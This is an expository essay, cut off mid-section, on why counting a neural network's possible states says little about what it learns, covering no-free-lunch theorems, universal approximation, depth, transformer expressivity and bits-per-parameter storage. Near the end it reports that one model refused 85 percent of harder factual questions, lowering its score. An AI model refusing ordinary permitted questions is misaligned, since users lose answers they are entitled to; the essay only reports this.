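# Why counting a network's possible states says little about what it will learn

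## What is counted, and the four questions a count might answer

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in data, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence, or a row of zeros and ones, and produces an answer. The parameters determine the answer it gives for each input. A training procedure changes them a little at a time until the network's answers on a collection of examples come close to the right ones.

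Even a small network has an astronomically large number of possible parameter settings. People have drawn very different conclusions from this: that such a machine must memorize its examples and learn nothing from them, that it can learn anything, that it can never be general, and that it will probably acquire bad goals. These are counting arguments, inferences from "there are more Xs than Ys" to "we should expect an X". Whether such an argument works depends on what one counts and which question one is using the count to answer.

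### How a network computes and trains

A standard network arranges simple units in layers, a layout that *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) describes as a directed graph. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant of its own, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A popular rule, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The architecture, meaning the arrangement of units and connections, stays fixed while the weights change.

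A small example network has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, then two layers of 40 units each, then a single output that counts as "1" if it is positive and "0" otherwise. It has 1,920 connection weights and 81 constants, for a total of 2,001 parameters. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network of this shape to see which functions randomly chosen weights compute.

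Besides the architecture, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list data, a task and a learning rule as the components of a deep learning system. The data are examples, inputs paired with correct answers. The task takes the form of a loss L, a number that is large when the network's answers on those examples are bad. The usual learning rule is some version of gradient descent:

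new weights = old weights − η × ∇L(old weights)

The gradient ∇L gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each step therefore moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η scales the size of the move. Training starts from random values and repeats this step many times.

Low error on the training examples is easy to get without learning anything. A lookup table that stores every example and guesses on all other inputs has zero training error. The error on new inputs is what matters, and the difference between the two errors is the generalization gap.

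### Weight states and run-time states

"The number of states of a network" can mean two different numbers. One is the number of weight states, where a weight state is one complete setting of all the parameters. A network with P parameters, each stored in b bits, has 2^(bP) weight states. For the small network at 16 bits per parameter, that is 2^32,016, a number with 9,638 digits.

The other number is a count of run-time states, the combinations of values that the units can hold while the network processes an input. N units that are each either on or off have 2^N such combinations, so the 80 inner units of the small network have 2^80, about 1.2 × 10^24. Recording how strongly each unit is on would give more. Training moves a network from one weight state to another, whereas processing an input changes only the run-time state.

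Many weight states compute the same function, so counting states does not count functions. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the simplest case, which is that swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of 40 units has 40! orderings, so for the small network, reordering alone can turn one weight state into about 6.7 × 10^95 others with identical behavior. With ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged.

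In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) calculated how much these duplicates matter for networks whose weights stay within fixed limits. They bounded the number of functions needed for every function the network can compute to lie within a distance ε of one of them. Ignoring the duplicates, this bound grows like (1/ε)^S, where S is the number of parameters. Accounting for rescaling lowers the exponent by one for each inner unit, and accounting for reordering divides the bound by the number of orderings. For the small network, the exponent falls from 2,001 to 1,921.

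That reduces the exponent modestly, but it counts only transformations that preserve the output exactly for every real-valued input. Far more weight states are duplicates when the task is to give yes-or-no answers to a short list of inputs, because most tiny changes to a weight don't change any answer. Valle Pérez and colleagues use the term "parameter-function map" for the mapping from each weight state to the function it computes. A function's volume is the share of weight states that compute it, under a stated probability distribution over the weights. Nothing in the arithmetic so far implies that these volumes are equal.

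### Seven bits in, one bit out

A string of seven bits can take 2^7 = 128 values. A function from seven bits to one bit is a list of 128 answers, one for each input, so there are 2^128 such functions, about 3.4 × 10^38.

Suppose a learner is given the correct answers for 64 of the inputs. This rules out nearly all the functions, but 2^64 of them, about 1.8 × 10^19, still fit the examples perfectly. For any unseen input, these remaining functions can be grouped into pairs that differ only on that input, so exactly half output 1 there and half output 0. A learner that gives them all equal weight therefore has no basis for preferring either answer. More examples do not help, because even after 127 labels two functions remain, and they give different outputs for the last input.

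The choice of learner makes no difference either. Whatever 64 guesses a learner makes for the unseen inputs, exactly one surviving function agrees with all of them and exactly one contradicts all of them. The learner makes 32 mistakes on average across the surviving functions, and between 24 and 40 for about 97 percent of them. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand, where the task is to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no features. These features allow eight possible bowls. Once six have been labeled, four labelings remain possible for the last two, and any pair of guesses about those two is fully right under one labeling, half right under two and fully wrong under one.

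This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning methods there are, loosely speaking, "as many" target functions on which the first has the lower error outside the training set as there are on which the second does. His most striking example is cross-validation, the practice of holding back some data and keeping whichever method predicts them best. Averaged over all target functions, keeping whichever method predicts them worst does equally well. The result holds when a wrong answer counts as an error of one and a right answer as zero, but Wolpert noted that it fails for squared error. The seven-bit task shows why: always answering "one half" gives an error of a quarter per input, while committing to 0 or 1 gives an error of one half on average.

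The argument here depends on weighting all 2^128 lists equally, and almost all of them have no pattern that would let one describe them briefly. At most one in 134 million has a description of 100 bits or fewer in a given programming language, by the bound that Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use for bit strings in general. Equal weighting therefore assumes that the answer almost certainly has no pattern. Real data do have patterns. When Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections, the labels shrank too much to have come from a uniform random source.

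In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proofs, not a claim that the world is patternless. He argues that a method does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it meets. He adds that it is not enough to reply that real problems are non-uniform, because one still has to say in which way, and averaging over all the possible ways makes every method equal again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this second average also assumes equal weights, which need justification just as much as the first. They seem right about that. They also keep the part of the theorem that needs no averaging, which is that no method that works from data alone succeeds on every task that some other method could learn. Gerbelot and colleagues quantify this limit. For any method that sees m examples, there is a task, perfectly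 solvable by some function, on which its expected error over all inputs is at least 1/2 − m/(2 × the number of possible inputs). With 64 examples and 128 inputs, that is a quarter, the error one gets by memorizing half of the answers and tossing a coin for the rest.

### Four questions about one task

Suppose the correct rule for the seven-bit task is "majority", which outputs 1 if at least four of the bits are ones. We can ask four questions about the small network and this rule.

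The question of expressivity is whether any weight state computes a given function. The set of all functions that some weight state computes is the hypothesis class. Majority is in this class, because we can write down weights that compute it. One unit in the first layer has a weight of 1 on every input and a constant of −3, so its output is zero unless four or more bits are ones. One unit in the second layer passes this output on, the output unit subtracts one half, and all other weights and constants are zero.

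Learnability is whether a given training method, starting from random weights and using only examples, finds the function in feasible time. The weights above don't show that it will, because gradient descent has no access to them. Learnability can be hard to analyze even when expressivity is trivial, as with the networks studied in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024). A network without any ReLU-like rule can compute only linear functions, however many layers it has. Yet its loss can have many minima and saddle points, and it takes substantial work to show where gradient descent ends up.

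Sample efficiency is how many of the 128 answers the learner must see before its error on the others falls below some threshold, such as 5 percent. No number of answers is enough for a learner that weighs all functions equally. A learner that considered only two candidates, majority and "copy the first bit", would need a single example on which they differ.

Those two candidates also illustrate inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to pick certain functions among those that fit. Majority and copy-the-first-bit agree on 84 of the 128 inputs. If all 64 training examples come from those 84, both rules fit perfectly but disagree on 44 of the 64 remaining inputs. If the true rule is majority, a learner that picks copy-the-first-bit has zero training error but gets 69 percent of the unseen inputs wrong, which is worse than random guessing. This is a failure of inductive bias, not of expressivity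 or training.

Textbooks usually divide a learner's avoidable error into only three parts. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), for example, uses approximation error (the best function in the class is not good enough), optimization error (training misses the best fit to the examples) and generalization error (the examples misrepresent the whole). Sample efficiency and inductive bias both fall under generalization error. They are closely related, because a learner needs few examples when its bias suits the target. But how many examples a learner needs and which rule it learns are different questions, and arguments about future AI often depend on the second.

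*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) distinguishes restriction biases, which remove functions from the class, from soft biases, which keep every function available but favor some over others. A network that can compute all 2^128 functions may therefore still be strongly biased toward some of them, and a list of the functions it can compute will not show that bias.

### Two errors to watch for

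One error is to treat the largest possible value as the typical one. The small network has 2^80 possible on-off patterns, but once its weights are fixed each input produces one pattern, so it can produce at most 128 of them on this task. The same error can occur with upper limits on learning. The VC dimension of a hypothesis class, a standard measure of its flexibility, is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. As Gerbelot and colleagues note, the VC dimension never exceeds the number of bits in the parameters. For the small network that limit is 32,016, which is correct but almost uninformative for a task with only 128 inputs.

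The other error is to treat all the items counted as equally probable. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds this error in creationist calculations of the odds against a working protein, which assume that the whole molecule assembles in one random draw and leave out the many small steps of selection. Gradient descent also proceeds by small steps, each of which depends on the examples. Even if training were a random draw, we would have to specify what it draws from. If every function is equally likely, the chance of drawing the majority function is 1 in 3.4 × 10^38. If every weight state is equally likely instead, the chance is the function's volume, which has to be measured.

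## Expressivity: what some setting of the weights can compute

If no weight state computes a function, the function's volume is zero and no training method can find it. A few lines of algebra can sometimes prove that no such state exists. For example, a single unit that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise cannot compute XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The input 00 requires b < 0, and the inputs 10 and 01 require w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b > 0, so the unit outputs 1 on the input 11, where XOR is 0. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) shows that adding an inner layer of two units makes it possible to compute XOR.

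### Universal approximation

With enough units in that inner layer, almost nothing remains out of reach. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one inner layer of N units, which compute

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and σ is any continuous function that approaches 0 for very negative sums and 1 for very positive ones. Cybenko proved that for every continuous function f and every tolerance ε > 0, some choice of N, weights and constants keeps G(x) within ε of f(x) for all such x. This is the universal approximation theorem. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989), Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved a version in which σ may also have jumps, and showed that n inner units are enough to produce any outputs exactly on any n inputs. One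 inner layer of 128 units can therefore compute each of the 2^128 functions from seven bits to one bit, given the right weights. Later work extended the theorem to every continuous σ that is not a polynomial, which covers ReLU.

For example, suppose such a network has one input, between 0 and 1, and f never changes faster than that input does. If each unit jumps from 0 to 1 at its own threshold, a hundred units can add up to a staircase with a hundred steps that stays within 0.01 of f everywhere.

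The same idea becomes infeasible with many inputs. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a construction that cuts the input space into cells of side δ and needs on the order of (1/δ)^d units for d inputs. For a small image of 784 pixels and δ = 0.1, that is 10^784 units. Some functions need far fewer. Barron showed in 1993 that, for a class of functions with limited fast oscillation, the error falls like 1/√m in the number of units m, whatever the number of inputs. But the universal theorem can cover all continuous functions only because Cybenko sets no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. Hornik and colleagues state that they do not address how many units a given accuracy requires.

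The theorem also gives no method for finding the weights. Cybenko's proof assumes that there is a continuous function such networks cannot approximate arbitrarily well, then derives a contradiction without constructing any weights. The theorem also takes f as given, whereas a learner has only examples of f, and it does not determine how many examples are enough. Outside the range of inputs the theorem covers, the network may output anything.

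Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few units, or the lack of a definite relation between inputs and answers. They were right, but those three causes include nearly everything that makes learning hard. Some older methods are universal too. Few people expect polynomials to learn language, yet Weierstrass proved in 1885 that they can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range.

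### The sawtooth

If one inner layer can approximate anything, the benefit of more layers must lie in the number of units. The standard example starts from the tent map, which two ReLU units compute for x between 0 and 1:

tent(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

Up to x = ½ the second unit is off and the output rises as 2x. Beyond ½ the output is 2 − 2x, which falls back to 0. A second copy of the tent can take this output as its input. As x goes from 0 to ½, the first tent's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second tent draws a complete tooth. As x goes from ½ to 1, the first tent's output falls from 1 to 0, and the second draws another tooth. Each further copy doubles the number of teeth, so k copies produce a sawtooth with 2^k straight pieces from only 2k units. Twenty-four copies use 48 units and give 16,777,216 pieces.

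A shallow network needs many more units to produce as many pieces, because adding functions at most adds their piece counts, while composing them can multiply the counts. A single inner layer of m ReLU units has at most m + 1 pieces along a line. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, applied this kind of limit to a classification task with n = 2^k evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. The sawtooth labels all of them correctly. A function with t pieces gives the same answer to long runs of neighboring points, and Telgarsky showed that it misclassifies at least a fraction (n − 4t)/(3n) of them. For k = 24, one inner layer of a million units therefore misclassifies at least a quarter of the points. More generally, a network with l layers of at most 2^((k−3)/l − 1) units each misclassifies at least a sixth of them. To keep the error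 below a sixth as k grows, a network with a fixed number of layers therefore needs exponentially many units in k.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to many kinds of unit and any number of inputs. For every k, there is a ReLU network with about 2k³ layers and 3k³ units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate. The outputs of any such pair differ by at least 1/64 on average over inputs between 0 and 1.

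The same paper also gives a less-cited limit, for randomly labeled points. In a network with p parameters and l layers, once the number of points exceeds roughly p·l² times a logarithmic factor, every setting of the weights very probably gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong. So a deep network can have 2^k pieces without being able to place them freely, as with the sawtooth, whose pieces all repeat the same tooth.

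The advantage of depth also depends on how one measures a network's complexity. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses a norm, which reflects the size of the weights instead of the number of units. By that measure, the sawtooth's complexity grows exponentially with the number of copies at any depth from two layers up, and depth brings little or no benefit. The construction also relies on the tent's exact scale. If the tent were half as tall, its output would never exceed ½, and it would return any input in that range unchanged. Composing a thousand copies would then give the same two pieces as one.

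### Counting the pieces of trained networks

With more than one input, the pieces become regions of the input space. Within each region, a fixed set of ReLU units is on and the network's output is a linear function of its input. The number of regions is therefore roughly the number of on-off run-time states the network uses. There is only one region when all weights are zero, but in some deep, narrow networks the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

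To see where real networks fall in this range, Hanin and Rolnick trained ReLU networks of various shapes on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits (*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, 2019). The networks labeled 95 to 98 percent of new images correctly. During training, Hanin and Rolnick repeatedly drew lines in the input space, each through the origin and a random training image, and computed exactly how many regions each line crossed. They used 100 lines in each of six training runs.

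At the random starting weights, the number of regions along a line was very close to the number of units. It dipped slightly early in training, rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 passes through the data. For a network with three layers of 64 units, this means about 200 regions on a line. A layer of 64 ReLU units can compute a zigzag of 64 pieces, each covering the whole range from 0 to 1, so three such layers can produce 64³ = 262,144 pieces along the same line. The trained networks could read digits with far fewer regions than that.

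In a follow-up, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick estimated that a network with random weights, N units and d inputs has on average at most about N^d/d! on-off patterns, regardless of the number of layers. For the small seven-input network with 80 inner units, that is about 4 billion, far fewer than the 2^80 conceivable combinations. In two-dimensional slices of the MNIST input space, the count started near the formula's value of N²/2 and changed little during training. It stayed of the same order even when the task was to memorize random labels, where more patterns would have helped.

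Part of the explanation is that the sawtooth is fragile. Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and constants, and most of the teeth disappeared. Suppose noise lowers the peaks in one layer from 1 to 0.95. The next tent turns these peaks into valleys at 0.1 instead of 0, and the three tents after that move the same points to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The pieces next to them then run from 0.8 to 1. They no longer cross ½, so the next layer cannot fold them. If noise instead pushes the peaks above 1, their tips become flat stretches at zero, which later tents leave flat. Noise causes such errors in every layer, and errors in the later layers affect thousands of teeth at once.

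In general, a unit adds many regions only if its input crosses its threshold many times. That requires either very steep functions or, as in the sawtooth, slopes and thresholds that fit together precisely. Hanin and Rolnick argue that random starting weights are unlikely to have either property and that gradient descent does not easily produce them.

Their theorem does not prove this last point, because it depends on two constants that could in principle grow during training, one for the steepness of the units and one for the concentration of their thresholds. The experiments are also small by current standards. Later experiments, which *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reviews, did find larger changes, but these were drops in the number of regions. The drops sometimes happen rather suddenly late in training, as the network becomes harder to fool with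 slightly altered inputs.

### One pass through a transformer

Current language models are transformers, and the main results on their expressivity concern circuits. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each. In each layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted average of information from other tokens to each token's list, and a small ReLU network then processes each list separately. Each layer processes all tokens in parallel, and the number of layers doesn't depend on the text's length.

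A circuit is an arrangement of logic gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the functions that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can compute when their depth does not grow with the input length n and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. (A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.) *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that one forward pass, a single run of the input through all the layers, can compute only functions in TC0 if the transformer stores its numbers with about log n bits. The proofs replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the total depth. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages n numbers.

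TC0 lies inside the class of functions that ordinary computers can calculate in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of n), but nobody has proved that it is smaller. Most researchers believe that it is, and that no fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size can, for instance, run an arbitrary program for n steps. If they are right, one forward pass cannot do this for all n. The bound also applies only as n grows. It does not rule out any function at a fixed input length, because a large enough circuit can store the whole table of answers.

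### Writing intermediate steps

A language model can write intermediate tokens before it answers, a practice known as chain of thought. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a calculation can run through the same layers many times, with each pass building on the results of earlier ones. Similarly, Telgarsky noted that three units, applied k times in a loop, compute the same sawtooth as the whole deep network.

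How much the intermediate tokens add depends on how many there are. The table gives the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect for transformers with about log n bits per number. The results in the two middle rows are for an idealized form of attention that averages only over the highest-scoring positions.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What some transformer can compute |
|---|---|
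| None, or about log n | Only functions in TC0 |
| About n | Every function that takes linear time, and none that needs more than quadratic time |
| Any power of n | Exactly the functions that take polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed list of rules. To imitate one, the transformer writes one token per step, recording what the head wrote and which way it moved. The hard part is working out which symbol is now under the head, because the transformer has no tape. It adds up all past movements to get the head's position, finds the most recent step when the head was there, and looks up what the head wrote at that step.

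A transformer is thus "Turing complete", as this property is usually called, only if there is no limit on the number of steps or on the text it can look back over. Precision must also grow, because attending evenly to n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n, which eventually rounds to zero if the number of bits is fixed. Several of the proofs allow numbers with arbitrarily many digits, while a 2026 proof for standard attention uses only about log n bits.

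Real models have a fixed number of bits and a limited context window, the text they can take in at once. With 100,000 tokens and a window of 256,000, there are 10^1,280,000 possible full windows. A model that always picks the most likely next token and drops the oldest must eventually repeat a window and then loop. A laptop is finite too, so this hardly counts against transformers. But Turing completeness describes an idealized machine whose weights a mathematician chose, and it does not distinguish a useful model from an untrained one with the same architecture.

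### What each kind of proof implies for training

Training always ends in some setting of the weights, whatever the data and method. If no setting computes a function, then no training method can learn it. Proving that some setting does compute the function does not show that any method will find that setting.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, give one proof of each kind for parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. They use average sensitivity, which is the number of bits in a string that would change the answer if flipped individually, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity this is n, since flipping any bit changes the answer. They proved that for a transformer with one layer and no intermediate tokens, average sensitivity grows no faster than √n times a power of log n, regardless of its weights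 or numerical precision. So no such transformer can compute parity for strings of every length.

The √n bound also rules out close approximations to parity. A function that agrees with parity on a fraction 1 − e of all strings has an average sensitivity of at least n(1 − 2e). As strings get longer, the bound therefore pushes e toward at least one half, which is no better than guessing. No optimizer, data set or training budget can change that, but a different architecture can, and two layers are enough in principle.

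Kozachinskiy and colleagues also constructed a four-layer transformer that computes parity. It uses standard attention and avoids several unrealistic assumptions of earlier constructions. However, they worked out its weights by hand, and gradient descent often fails to learn parity.

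## Storage: where counting states gives a real limit

We can prove a limit on how much a network can store from the number of weight states alone, so the limit holds for every architecture and every training method. By contrast, Kozachinskiy and colleagues had to analyze how attention works to prove that one-layer transformers cannot compute parity.

### The proof

Suppose a sender picks one of the 2^K strings of K bits, trains a network on it, and passes on only the weights. A receiver, who already has the architecture and a fixed procedure for querying the network, must recover the string. The procedure always gets the same answer from the same weights, so each weight state can stand for only one string. P parameters of b bits each have 2^(bP) weight states, so the receiver can recover at most 2^(bP) different strings. All 2^K strings are recoverable only if K is at most bP. The network's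 storage capacity, the number of bits of arbitrary data it can hold, is therefore at most bP.

If the sender picks the string at random, the chance that the receiver recovers all of it is at most 2^(bP − K). This bound halves with each bit over the limit, so at 20 bits over it is about one in a million. Better training cannot raise it, because the bound holds however the weights were chosen.

The same count also shows that a network cannot represent some functions. The small network from earlier has 32,016 bits, far more than the 128 labels of a seven-bit function. With 20 inputs it would have 2,521 parameters, or 40,336 bits, but a function from 20 bits to one bit is a list of 1,048,576 labels. At most one in 2^1,008,240 of these functions is therefore in the hypothesis class, though the count does not show which ones. Majority on 20 bits is in the class, and it needs only a few nonzero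 weights because its million labels all follow from one short rule.

The limit applies only to arbitrary data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that no such limit exists for a single fixed dataset, because someone could build that dataset into the architecture and need no parameters. To measure how much a network stores, researchers have to train it on data nobody could have predicted.

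### Bits per parameter in trained models

Allen-Zhu and Li did this with invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun, for a total of 47.6 bits. The researchers turned these details into English sentences for between 10,000 and 10 million people, trained transformers with 1 million to 500 million parameters on the text, and then measured the probability each model gave to the correct details. There were 200 possible birth cities, so a model that gives the right one a probability of 1 has stored log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, and a model that gives it a probability of 1/200 has stored nothing.

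When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varying words, the best models of every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, so these models used about a quarter of the 8 bits per parameter that the proof allows. Rounding to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

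The quality of the training text also affected how much the models stored. In one experiment, where seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful information as they did without the junk, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Putting a special token in front of the useful passages reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens instead of text. Each token had 2,048 equally likely values, so every sequence contained exactly 704 bits. They measured how many bits a trained model saved when they used its predictions to compress its training sequences. As they added sequences, the total saved rose and then leveled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Across models of up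 to about 7 million parameters, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision. Doubling the precision doubles the limit bP, but it raised actual storage by only 9 percent.

The gap between 2 bits and roughly 3.6 is hard to attribute to a single cause. The biography models also had to learn English sentences, and they saw each fact at most 1,000 times. In the random-token experiment, a model with 6.9 million parameters could store about 36,000 sequences, and when trained on a dataset of that size, it saw each sequence about 57,000 times.

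Longer training raises the figure. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-token measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. The paper is mainly about adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train on top of a frozen network. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter when attached to the parts of the network that process each token separately, but only 2.03 when attached to the attention layers.

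In another test by Tan and colleagues, the frozen network had random weights, and an adapter on it stored 0.71 bits per parameter. The network's outputs were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2 percent. When they added one trainable number to scale the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter. So a parameter's capacity in bits isn't fixed, although 2 to 4 is a fair rule of thumb for ordinary transformers after long training.

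At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 3.15 gigabytes. The weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits exceed all the factual knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Their guess covers only the facts, because the texts contain some 20 billion words, and about 0.7 bits per word would be too few to store the wording.

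This arithmetic also limits how far a language model can work as a lookup table. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store one bit for every 520 tokens. Even at the proven maximum of 16 bits per parameter, it could store only one bit for every 117 tokens. Such a model can still recite some passages, especially ones that occur often, but it can store only a tiny part of the text word for word. If it does well on the rest, it must be using regularities that many passages share.

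The limit does not determine which bits a network stores. Tan and colleagues added random two-digit secrets to the training records for a task. Supervised training, which shows the model the right answers, stored 92 percent of the secret bits in an adapter. Reinforcement learning, which only rewards the model's own correct attempts, stored none of them in the same kind of adapter, because the model almost never produced a secret by chance.

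### A challenge from random facts

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, report results that seem to break the pattern. They generated random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn all of them without error. Width here means the length of the list of numbers the network keeps for each token. They tuned the training settings far more thoroughly than earlier studies had and showed the network each fact up to 40,000 times.

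As the number of facts N grew from 45 to 49,920, the width needed rose only from about 3 to 19. The best fit was

width ≈ 2.76 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.1

A power law did not fit. The number of parameters in a transformer's layers grows with the square of the width, so by this formula storing a thousand times as many facts requires only modestly more layer parameters. Basareh and colleagues concluded that language models may be able to hold substantially more knowledge than earlier measurements suggested.

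The proof shows that the layers cannot store all the facts. The largest dataset has 49,920 facts, and the answer to each is one of 16,640 entities. Specifying an answer takes about 14 bits, so the facts amount to about 700,000 bits. The layers have 4,617 parameters, so each would have to hold an average of 152 bits, nearly five times what a 32-bit number can hold.

The missing storage is in the embedding table, which gives every entity and every relation its own row of trainable numbers. With 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, the table has about 316,000 parameters. Basareh and colleagues did this count themselves:

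| Facts | Width needed | Share of parameters in the table | Bits per parameter, layers only | Bits per parameter, table included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 1,560 | 10.3 | 79% | 9.8 | 2.06 |
| 12,480 | 16.0 | 95% | 45.3 | 2.15 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

With the table included, storage levels off at about 2.2 bits per parameter, close to the figure for the invented biographies. The width could grow so slowly because each new entity added its own parameters. Ordinary language models have a fixed vocabulary and spell out new names from existing tokens, so a new name adds no parameters.

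Basareh and colleagues confirmed this in another experiment. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but built them from fewer entities and more relations, which shrank the table from 9,217 rows to 192. As the table shrank, the layers had to store more of the information, and the width needed rose from 6 to 45. Averaged over all parameters, storage was about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large table and 1.8 with the small one.

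Basareh and colleagues also cite a 2025 theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato, which shows that a transformer can memorize N labels with only about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For a million random yes-or-no labels, that is roughly a thousand parameters, so each would have to hold about a thousand bits. The theorem is still consistent with the limit because it allows the precision b to grow. A network with 16-bit weights cannot store labels this way.

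Facts with some structure needed less width than random facts, but only with the thorough tuning. If "sibling of" always holds in both directions, half the facts follow from the other half, and from 360 facts upward the best networks were narrower than for random facts. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, both kinds of facts needed the same width. Whether training exploited the structure therefore depended on settings that change neither P nor b.

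### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

Companies often keep the size of their models secret. One way to estimate it is to test which facts a model has stored, because a model can't work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, scored models on 1,311 such questions, in seven grades of obscurity. The hardest include questions about the research fields of little-cited computer scientists.

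Among 93 models with public weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The logarithm of the parameter count explained 91 percent of the variation in scores. Estimates of a single model's size from its score are much rougher, with a 90 percent band that runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the band is 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. This range relies on extrapolation, since very few of the public models have more than a trillion parameters.

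Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In 41 such models, the total number of parameters explained 67 percent of the variation, while the number used per token explained 41 percent. This makes sense if facts are spread over all the weights, including those the model doesn't use for most tokens.

Newer models did not know more for their size. Among 100 models from September 2023 to June 2026, the score at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.19). On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends more on reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month, consistent with the "densing law" that capability per parameter doubles every few months. So parameter count is a much better predictor of how many obscure facts a model can recall than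 of how well it reasons.

The score tracks size because training texts mention some facts far more often than others, and larger models retain more of the rare ones. The storage limit alone does not explain this fit. Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits. If the other answers are similar, the whole test would take about 12,000 bits, which 6,000 parameters could store at 2 bits each. The fit depends on models learning from ordinary text, and a small model trained on the answers would not follow it.

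The choice of questions also builds some correlation with model size into the test. Li graded the questions with six reference models of increasing size and dropped the roughly 15 percent that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. SimpleQA, a factual test by other researchers, gave almost the same R², 0.90, though on only ten models.

Refusals also distort the scores, because they count as not knowing the answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51 percent, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73 percent. On one of the harder grades, the newer model refused to answer 85 percent of the questions and the older one 15 percent, so much of the difference is probably due to the newer model refusing more often rather than storing less knowledge.

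### Copying with a fixed-size memory

A network's weights hold what it retains from training. Anything it retains from the text it is currently processing has to fit into its run-time state, and counting the possible values of that state gives a similar limit.

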